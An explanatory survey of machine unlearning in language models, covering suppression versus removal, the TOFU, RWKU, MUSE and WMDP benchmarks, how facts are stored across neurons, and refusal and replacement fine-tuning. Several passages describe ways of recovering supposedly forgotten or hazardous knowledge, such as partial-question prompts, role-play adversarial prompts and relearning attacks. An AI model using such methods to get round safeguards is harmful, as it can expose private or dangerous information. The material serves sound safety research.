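# Can alignment fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make a language model forget specific knowledge?

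## What it means for a language model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest, without retraining it from scratch. People want to use it to protect the privacy of those whose data is in the training text, to stop models reproducing copyrighted work, and to keep dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, from people who would misuse it. Researchers first studied it in simpler models, such as image classifiers. For large language models, which can produce any text, the term now covers two different aims. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call them removal, which takes the effect of some data out of the model, and suppression, which keeps some content out of its answers.

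A developer who wants a finished model to stop stating a fact can change its answers with the same training methods that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Whether these methods can also remove the fact depends on how the model learned it and on what counts as forgetting.

### How a model picks up facts

A language model starts out as a text predictor. Its parameters, or weights, are billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly changes these numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in a huge collection of documents. The weights come to hold facts as a by-product, without anyone entering them, because storing the fact that Paris is the capital of France helps the model predict the word after "the capital of France is".

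Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of forgetting in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. The probability the model gave to the invented facts jumped right after it trained on a passage, then fell as training moved on to other text. Over ten exposures, 100 training steps apart, the small gains accumulated. Identical copies of a passage produced bigger jumps than reworded versions, but those gains also faded faster, and the two methods had similar results by the end of the run. With reworded passages, the model did almost as well on paraphrased test sentences as on the original wording.

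A pretrained model learns a fact through many small weight updates, from documents that may not share a sentence, so there is no single update that could be undone to remove the fact.

### What alignment training adds

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Developers use three main kinds of further training to teach it to answer questions and decline harmful requests.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-word prediction training on a much smaller set of example conversations. The model learns to imitate the answers in them, including refusals.

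Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and either a second model trained on human judgements or an automatic check assigns each one a reward. Training makes high-reward answers more probable, while a penalty usually keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself.

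Each of these methods adjusts how probable an answer is, given a prompt. The weights change in whatever way achieves that, and none of the methods targets a stored fact directly.

### The forget set, the retain set and the usual objective

To unlearn something, a developer first has to write down what it is. The forget set holds the examples whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Most training-based methods then minimise a single sum, which appears in the same form in Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, and in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026):

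total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is typically the ordinary training loss averaged over the retain set, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the correct answers there. The forget loss varies by method. The simplest method, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the ordinary loss, so that training makes the correct answer less probable. Refusal fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss on a substitute answer such as "I do not know". The number λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. A small λ removes the target quickly but may also remove other knowledge. Raising λ protects that knowledge, though the target may survive if λ is too large. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that some methods also add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

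Every term that measures forgetting here is based on the probability of an answer to a prompt. Training can make the total very low even if no one has checked what knowledge remains in the weights.

### Three standards of success

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 fictional authors that GPT-4 invented. One of them, Hina Ameen, writes about geology and was born in Karachi. Suppose a developer has trained a model on all 200 biographies and now wants it to forget everything about Ameen, including her birthplace. What would count as success?

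The strictest definition of forgetting, retraining equivalence, requires the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a second model trained from the same starting point on only the other 199 authors. Training involves chance, so two such retrained models will differ slightly from each other. The formal definition, exact unlearning, therefore compares probability distributions over the resulting weights. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet this definition.

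Many researchers call retraining the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues put that phrase in quotation marks because a retrained model can still produce the unwanted content. For example, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce a certain number it has never seen. Similarly, a model that says Ameen was born in Pakistan, or perhaps even in Karachi, has not necessarily leaked anything. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to choose names that fit the place of birth, so a model that was never trained on her biography might guess the answer from her name alone.

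Suppression is a much weaker standard, which a model meets if it does not state the fact under ordinary questioning. It may refuse, name another city or produce nonsense. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example in the other direction, from birthplace to name. They asked the model Zephyr-7B-beta for the full name of the geology author from Karachi. Before unlearning, it gave Ameen's name. Afterwards, it replied that the name "is not mentioned" and added the stray word "sierpina".

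Removal is the standard that matters to someone worried about attackers. It requires that nobody can recover Karachi from the weights by any test that does not itself supply the answer. This exception is needed because some tests can produce an answer the model never knew. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes attacks that can do this by tuning the numbers fed into a model until the wanted answer comes out. Because removal is a claim about all possible tests, failed attempts at recovery cannot quite prove it, though one success can refute it. Maini and colleagues cite an earlier result that unlearning cannot be audited in certain settings, even with a complete record of the training.

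Retraining equivalence guarantees removal only if the retained data do not imply the fact. Suppose the developer deletes only Ameen's birthplace, and the weights still hold the name of the hospital where Ameen was born and the city it is in. The model can then infer Karachi in two steps, and a model retrained on the same remaining data could do the same. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that target facts remain reliably inferable through such chains when an unlearning method treats each fact as an isolated item.

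### A fact that is unspoken and still there

Experiments readily show the gap between suppressing knowledge and removing it. Evaluators commonly have a model pick the most probable word at each step, then check the resulting answer. Maini and colleagues warn that this procedure can create an "illusion of forgetting", in which a wrong answer becomes the most probable while the right one keeps the probability it had before. For example, the model might now answer Lahore, with the correct answer, Karachi, only slightly less probable.

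Ren and colleagues report a clearer case from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who tested models after gradient ascent on the fictional authors. The models typically made up an answer when given a complete question from the forget set, but could still produce the correct one when given only part of the question. In the running example, the full question about Ameen's birthplace would yield some other city, while a fragment of it would yield Karachi. The fragment did not contain the answer, so unless a model that never saw the biography guesses equally well, the answer came from the weights, and gradient ascent had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

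*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to explain how a model can stop revealing a secret while still retaining it. Most of the network builds an internal representation of the prompt, and a final part, the decoder, turns that representation into words. If training makes the decoder insensitive to the secret, almost no information about it reaches the output. But the amount of information in the internal representation depends only on the earlier part of the network, and the paper derives a lower bound on it that stays above zero whatever the decoder does. This shows that a model can retain knowledge its outputs don't reveal, but experiments are needed to determine how often a given method has this result.

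In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of mostly gradient-based unlearning methods and found none that produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They use the term "attenuation" for a level between suppression and true forgetting, where the internal traces of the knowledge have weakened but not disappeared.

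### Sorting methods by what they aim at

Ren and colleagues group unlearning methods by goal, rather than by technique as earlier surveys did. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge from the weights. They include gradient ascent and its many variants, as well as task arithmetic, which trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Suppression-intended methods restrict what the model produces, though it may still encode the data. Some train the model to refuse or to give plausible wrong answers. Others scramble its internal representations of the topic, add instructions to the prompt, or block forbidden words as the model writes.

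Some alignment methods are meant to suppress knowledge, and others are meant to remove it. Refusal training is designed to suppress, and Bogen and colleagues remark that suppression methods in general resemble alignment more than unlearning. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which is derived from preference training but uses only rejected answers, counts as a method intended to remove knowledge.

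The labels describe what the designers hoped to achieve, and Ren and colleagues doubt that they achieved it. They discuss a finding about three groups of questions on fictional authors: forgotten ones, retained ones, and ones the model had never seen. If gradient ascent had erased the forgotten authors, the model should represent questions about them much like the never-seen ones. Instead, the forgotten questions formed a separate cluster, far from both other groups. Mixing a forgotten question into an ordinary one also spoiled the answer to the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model treats the forgotten material as a signal to behave ignorantly, which is a form of suppression.

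### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from four public test collections.

The TOFU benchmark contains 20 questions and answers on each of 200 invented authors. A model is fine-tuned on all of them and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the fine-tuning is the only source of the facts, evaluators can train a comparison model on just the retained authors with little compute. For each forgotten question, they compute how probable wrong answers are relative to a paraphrase of the right one, and a statistical test checks whether these ratios are distributed as in the comparison model. A second score measures performance on the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. When Maini and colleagues tried four baseline methods on the smallest set of authors to forget, the test distinguished every resulting model from the comparison model. On larger sets,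 the models that passed the test had become unusable, and one reply about an author's future career ended in "running running running".

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget 200 real and very famous people, such as Stephen King. It supplies only the target's name, with no forget set or retain set to train on. The 13,131 test items on the targets include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts designed to elicit the knowledge, for example through role play. Another 11,379 items test neighbouring knowledge that the model should retain. In the original experiments, fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts elicited facts that direct questions no longer did. Researchers still use the collection to test both forgetting and retention. For example, *RepSelect* (2026) unlearned ten of the people together and used 275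 questions about ten others to detect collateral forgetting.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text: BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. It checks whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it answers questions about them, and whether an outsider could detect that it trained on them. It also measures retained knowledge and how a method copes with larger forget sets and repeated requests. The detection score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and its ideal value is zero. A method can overshoot, because text stands out as much when the model assigns it an abnormally low probability as when the probability is too high. Only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe leakage. On the news articles, *GROM* (2026) still reports scores above 100 for NPO and for gradient ascent with a retain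 loss, against −3.80 for its own method, which edits the weights directly without gradient training.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for dangerous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. To keep the benchmark safe to publish, the questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of real weapons information rather than the information itself. Successful unlearning lowers accuracy on these questions towards 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, while scores on general tests hold up. A low score alone can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it and picks a wrong answer.

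Shankar and colleagues judge that TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP all capture suppression well but fall short of certifying removal. Only TOFU and MUSE can test retraining equivalence, because the model learns the material in a short fine-tuning run that evaluators can repeat without that material. This setup is less realistic. Ren and colleagues observe that freshly fine-tuned knowledge is more separate from everything else in the model than pretrained knowledge is, and that further training of any kind tends to wear it away. RWKU and WMDP test knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers need to unlearn, but they have no retrained model for comparison.

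### Why nobody knows the true forget set

For Hina Ameen, the forget set is twenty questions and answers. For Stephen King, it would have to include every document from which the model learned about him: encyclopedia entries, interviews, reviews, fan forums, and passing mentions in articles about other people. Each of these may have contributed a little, given how Chang and colleagues saw facts accumulate. Jin and colleagues compare finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the training text of most deployed models is inaccessible, so outsiders cannot begin the search.

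Even someone who had the full training text would still have to decide what belongs to the target. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted image of him but leaving photographs of people in Halloween costumes would remove too little, while going on to delete comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much.

In Zhang and colleagues' formal account, the true forget set is unobservable and has no clear bounds, and the developer trains on some fraction of it. The model may then learn to avoid the questions in that fraction while still answering others about the same person. The true retain set is everything outside the true forget set, so the developer has no complete list of what to protect either. On TOFU, where both lists are complete, Maini and colleagues still found that unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of the retained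 fictional authors most, of real authors less, and of general facts hardly at all.

A nearly complete forget set is conceivable for private individuals who appear in only a few documents, and Maini and colleagues expect most deletion requests to come from them. For well-known people, Jin and colleagues propose having the original model write texts about the person and training on those instead. This forget set reflects what the model readily produces when asked, so it can miss knowledge that only an unusual prompt would bring out.

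## Where facts are stored in the weights, and why they are hard to single out

Even with a perfect forget set, a developer would have to decide which of the model's billions of weights to change. A database stores each record at an address that can be cleared to delete it, but language models have no known equivalent. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they observe. Researchers do know a fair amount about how a model recalls a fact, and they have tried several ways to find where the fact is stored.

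### How a feed-forward layer helps recall a fact

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called a state, for each token. The state passes through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters), and each layer adds something to it. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer then works on each token's state separately.

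A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the current state, its activation, and then adds a fixed vector to the state, multiplied by that number:

new state = old state + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i on this token, and vᵢ is the neuron's output vector. The activation depends on the text, but the vector stays the same unless the weights change. Researchers often compare the layer to a key-value memory. A neuron's input weights act as a key that certain states match, and its output vector is the value that a match retrieves.

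*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that divides recall into stages. Given the prompt "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", early layers combine the tokens of the name. Feed-forward layers then add stored facts about the person, including the sport, to the model's running state. Guo and colleagues call this stage fact lookup. In the next stage, attribute extraction, later components pick out the sport, carry it to the end of the prompt and turn it into the word "golf".

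Training can therefore stop the model from saying "golf" by breaking the lookup, so that the information never enters the running state. It can also do so by breaking the extraction, in which case the state still contains the sport, and a different question format or a little more training may bring it out.

### Causal tracing and ROME

The best-known attempt to locate facts comes from Meng and colleagues, who introduced both a search method, causal tracing, and an editing method, ROME, in 2022. Causal tracing damages the model's view of a prompt and then looks for the piece of internal state that repairs the answer. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original state at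 one token and one layer, or a few neighbouring layers:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy name, one state restored) − p(Seattle | noisy name)

A large effect means the restored state carried information about Seattle. On average, the largest effects came from fairly early feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME uses this result to choose where to edit. It treats a weight matrix in one feed-forward layer (layer 6 in GPT-J) as a table of keys and values, and changes it slightly so that the subject's key retrieves a new value. After the edit, the model might place the Space Needle in another city. The method works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored.

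Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, an edit should work best there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and ran ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false target, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still overwrite them by editing layer 6. Edits at layer 6 averaged 99% of the possible rise, and edits at every other layer except the last averaged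 more than 96%.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, which is closer to unlearning. They trained GPT-J to make "Spain" less probable after the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Knowing the traced location helped no more than before. Across all their variants and four editing methods, the location explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

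Their proposed explanation is that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing finds where the running state carries the information, which may not be the best place to change the answer. The experiments covered short English prompts and two models no larger than GPT-J, and compared whole layers rather than smaller units.

If the override explanation is right, an edit can succeed without removing the fact. Suppose layer 17 supplies the fact and an edit to layer 6 overrides it. The edit counts as a success because the scores measure only the probabilities of answers, but the weights in layer 17 are unchanged. High edit success at almost every layer is therefore a reason to doubt that a successful edit has removed the fact.

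### Why a fact has no simple address

Even a neuron, which is much smaller than a layer, can be hard to match to a single fact, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic gave the example of one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report by 新智元.

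The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron activations. The best-known study of it is Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, September 2022). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 in neuron A and 0 in neuron B mean "dog", while 1 in A and 0.5 in B mean "apple". This works as long as few concepts occur together, since the sum of two combinations may look like a third. One small test model had to store 400 features with only 30 neurons.

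In this example, switching off neuron A to delete "dog" also ruins "apple". Each layer holds thousands of concepts, so any change to a neuron's weights could also affect subjects that nobody would think to put in the retain set.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways this can happen. Suppose a model has only two concepts and two neurons, A and B. It represents "dog" by raising both activations and "apple" by raising A and lowering B. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two combinations are at right angles, so removing the "dog" combination could leave "apple" untouched. Switching off either neuron would damage both concepts. Whether a fact can be singled out therefore depends partly on whether we examine single neurons or combinations of them.

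The same sharing makes it hard to locate the neurons behind a particular memory. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of passages that models had memorized, in which search methods picked out largely the same neurons for different passages.

### The dispute over readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence. He re-examined the standard example of superposition, a well-known image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He found nothing later in the network that recovered the car feature from those neurons. He attributed the unreadable neurons in the model's final layers to design problems that newer models have mostly fixed.

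For language models, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two. He says many neurons that seem to mix topics started with a single topic and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

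A technical companion published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues grant that some are polysemantic. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

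Two replies question how widely these results apply. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results are based on and suggests testing with gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to break a model's safeguards. This matters for unlearning because attackers will not limit themselves to ordinary text. A description of a neuron based on ordinary documents will miss any second role that appears only under strange prompts.

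inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. For each, the study measured how many neurons must stay active on a token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, the original test had left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

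These figures weaken the hope that a larger model would give a developer fewer places to look. They count everything a model does to predict a token, including grammar, so they don't directly measure how many neurons hold one fact. They also don't refute Cammarata's 90%, because inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether the neurons' labels are right.

The study most relevant to forgetting, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the running state as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention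 John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 reports from their post that 15 of the 18 test facts took between 44 and 273 neurons. This is a small fraction of the roughly 460,000 in a model of that size, but far too many to say that a fact is stored in a single place. The neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, which is why Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but still readable. When they intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model lost García Márquez's name but kept enough related knowledge to guess Borges, another Latin American writer.

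If the researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic are right about readability, collateral forgetting would be easier to predict, but not necessarily smaller. In Cammarata's account, a neuron in a small network may cover many kinds of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each. Weakening that shared neuron to remove one kind of car would damage the others. The damage would be concentrated on closely related subjects, rather than scattered over unrelated ones as it would be if neurons mixed subjects arbitrarily. This fits what Maini and colleagues saw on TOFU, where unlearning some fictional authors did the most damage to the model's knowledge of the remaining fictional authors.

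### Does the missing map explain the damage?

In practice, training often cannot remove one fact from a language model without disturbing others. One possible explanation is that nobody has a map from weights to facts, so training has to change weights throughout the model, which affects other facts too. This argument has gaps, even though its conclusion is often true.

Researchers can partly locate where a model stores facts. They can find layers that carry information about an athlete, describe what many neurons do, and list neurons that contribute to a given answer. But they don't have a complete list of the weights that store any one fact, or of everything else that depends on those weights.

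Gradient training calculates how much a tiny change to each weight would alter the loss on the current examples, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Nearly every weight has some influence, so nearly every weight changes. The gradient shows which weights influence the answer, but some of the most influential ones may only help turn stored knowledge into words. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they let a procedure choose which individual weights to switch off in order to change a fact. When the procedure could act anywhere in the model, it switched off a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components. So the difficulty may be as much that training targets the wrong weights as that facts are spread across many of them. This would also fit the judgement of Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that most of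 the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

A widespread update need not do widespread harm, either. For a small change Δw to the weights,

change in retain loss ≈ (gradient of retain loss) · Δw

If a small weight update Δw is at right angles to the gradient of the retain loss, that loss stays almost the same, however many weights change. A developer can therefore protect other knowledge by choosing the direction of the update, without knowing what any weight stores. The approximation becomes inaccurate for large updates, and this method protects only the knowledge that the retain examples represent.

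Knowing where a fact is stored matters most when someone wants to remove it from a finished model without retraining from scratch, which is the problem unlearning research addresses. Retraining doesn't require knowing the location, but it does require a complete list of the documents to leave out and paying for a new training run. Developers could also avoid the search by assigning certain material to removable parts of the model during pretraining. If the goal is only to change what a model says, the results of Hase and colleagues suggest that editing almost any layer will work.

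### Unlearning confined to located components

Several teams have tested whether knowing roughly where facts are stored makes them easier to change. Guo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, chosen from a set of 1,567 who play basketball, baseball or football. In one version, training could change only the feed-forward layers responsible for fact lookup. To find these layers, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the sport from the model's running state, and picked the layers where accuracy rose sharply. In other versions, training could change only the components that causal tracing had selected, or all the weights.

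A model can learn to give the new answer to the original prompt without losing the old knowledge, so Guo and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions. Only the lookup edits carried over well to this format, producing the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other set of components. The team then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when causal tracing had guided the edits, compared with about 20% for the lookup edits.

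Probes suggest that edits guided by causal tracing mainly changed how the model turned the information into an answer. After these edits, a probe could still read the true sport from the early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. This may explain the null result of Hase and colleagues. A search based on the final output tends to favour the components that extract the information, so its failure does not mean that every method of locating facts is useless.

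The relearning result comes from only one task, though. On a second dataset of mixed facts, relearning failed whichever components the team had edited, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. When the team changed the sport of every basketball player at once, the lookup edits had only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Most of the experiments also replaced a fact with a false one, which gives training a specific target that pure forgetting lacks.

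Later work confirms that the choice of components matters but doesn't settle how to choose them. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and others (not the MUSE team), which found that when unlearning succeeds, the reason is not that it targets the parameters localization methods select. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that handle both images and text. It used NPO to make them forget people's identities. Training only the feed-forward layers with the strongest tracing effects improved both forgetting and retention. Training the same number of randomly chosen layers lowered scores on the forget set but also badly damaged retention. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but changing them barely reduced the model's knowledge of the targets. A strong tracing effect is therefore not a reliable guide on its own to which layers to change,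 as Hase and colleagues had found with text.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) tests LOCUS, a method for finding the modules that hold particular knowledge, on the hazardous-knowledge questions of WMDP. LOCUS pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. It replaces a module's activation on the hazardous prompt with the one from the harmless prompt and measures how far the score for the right answer falls. It then makes the opposite replacement, putting the hazardous prompt's activation into the harmless run, and checks whether the score rises. The first replacement tests whether the module is needed for the knowledge, and the second tests whether the module can supply it.

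Within the chosen modules, LOCUS looks for directions in the activations that distinguish hazardous prompts from harmless ones. It discards the part of these directions that overlaps with directions important for general ability, and weakens the rest. If the columns of Q are the remaining directions, the new weight matrix is

W′ = W(I − sQQᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At s = 1, the module no longer responds to anything along those directions. A final round of training lowers the score further, while avoiding changes that would affect general ability. The results for the model Qwen3-8B were:

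| Method | Accuracy on hazardous questions | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference (ascent with a retain loss) | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Representation-based method | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

LOCUS's main advantage is that it preserves more of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on all weights makes the model forget nearly as much, but it reduces general performance by 12.6%, about three times as much as LOCUS does. Results were similar for two other models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Phi-4-mini-instruct.

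Das and Roy's measurements also show that the knowledge is not confined to a few modules. In Qwen3-8B, the top fifth of modules accounted for about 58% of the total causal effect and the top two fifths for about 79%, with the rest spread thinly over the others. Allowing changes to 1% of the parameters instead of 0.1% lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 53.7% to 41.2%. Allowing 5% lowered it only to 38.8%, while general performance fell from 96.1% to 91.8%. Even 38.8% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. LOCUS slowed the return of the knowledge under further training, but strong enough training still restored part of it. The target was a whole field of knowledge, which may be easier to locate than a single fact.

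### When the location is known

All these experiments share a problem that Boglioni and colleagues describe. If a researcher uses a search method to locate the knowledge, then scores unlearning by whether it changes those weights, the score measures only agreement with the search method. Boglioni's team avoided this by choosing the location before training the model on the facts.

The experiment used 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, with details such as phone numbers and birth cities, and divided them into six groups. Each group was assigned its own random 5% of the eligible weights in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training text that mentioned someone from a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups then served as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

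Current unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they targeted the right weights with little or no precision, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient method the true locations, it erased the details well and withstood the attacks better than the leading methods. This is the best evidence so far that not knowing where facts are stored hinders unlearning, and that a sufficiently good map would help.

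This design makes facts easier to locate than ordinary training would, because the people to forget and the people to keep never shared the weights that learned their details. In an ordinary model they might. Llama's "John" neuron is easy to interpret, but switching it off to remove the name of the password cracker would also weaken the answer about the Gospel. The neuron's output vector only makes "John" more likely. The fact about the tool lies partly in the input weights that make the neuron fire on password questions, and partly in the many other neurons that contribute to the answer. Selective forgetting would have to cut the connection from password questions and leave the one from Gospel questions, even though both run through the same neuron.

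## Fine-tuning on refusals, reversed gradients and preference losses

Alignment methods try to remove a fact without first finding where the model stores it. The simplest train on a fixed list of questions and answers. They differ mainly in what they replace the fact with and how strongly they suppress the old answer.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal tuning puts "I don't know" or something similar in place of the true answer and minimises

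refusal loss = −log p("I don't know" | question)

along with the retain loss. This loss can't fall below zero, and its target is a normal English sentence, so the model has something sensible to say.

The weakness of this method is that the loss covers only the words of the refusal. A language model computes the probability of an answer one token at a time, so the loss includes the probability of "I", then of "don't" after "I", and so on, but not the probability of "Karachi" after "Hina Ameen was born in". Training changes how the model begins its reply, but if someone gets it past those first words, the old continuation may be as probable as ever.

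Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested refusal tuning on ten of the famous people in RWKU, using the small model Phi-3 Mini. They asked each question in nine paraphrases, each both alone and after three unrelated questions with their answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. The original model answered 78.6% of the direct questions correctly in at least one version, and after refusal tuning it still answered 74.8%. Its knowledge of neighbouring subjects also fell only slightly, from 60.8% to 59.2%.

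Better coverage of the forget set may fix much of this, at a price. The same team built a second dataset, Less Prominent Facts, with 100 questions to forget about five niche historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. When they trained on five wordings of each question towards a fixed refusal, worst-case accuracy fell from 76% to 1%. But accuracy on related historical facts also fell, from 60.1% to 51.3%, and a judge model clearly preferred the original model's replies to everyday requests. Singh and colleagues trace the damage to the first few steps. A refusal is very improbable at the start, so the gradient towards it is as large as it can be. The retain gradient is zero at that moment, because the model still matches its frozen copy. Training therefore makes large changes before anything opposes them. (Their own method, JensUn, uses a loss whose gradient starts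 near zero.)

A model tuned to refuse is also not equivalent to a retrained model, which would guess. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned a model to refuse questions about ten TOFU authors and compared it with a retrained model. The two differed on the statistical test, with a p-value of about two in a billion.

### Replacement answers

A developer can instead train the model to say something else. In an early and much-cited attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), a model was fine-tuned on alternative continuations of text about the novels. Before training, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Afterwards it answered "a talking cat and a dragon". When a sentence began with Ron and Hermione, the original model continued it with the Gryffindor common room, and the fine-tuned model with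 a park and a game of basketball. However, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reports that removing knowledge of Harry Potter is harder than the original paper suggested.

Replacement answers keep the model fluent and on topic, but someone has to write them, and confident false answers create a new problem. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used another language model to write the replacements and aimed for vague answers instead of false ones. For a question about a fictional person's email address, a good replacement is that fans can get in touch through conventional electronic channels.

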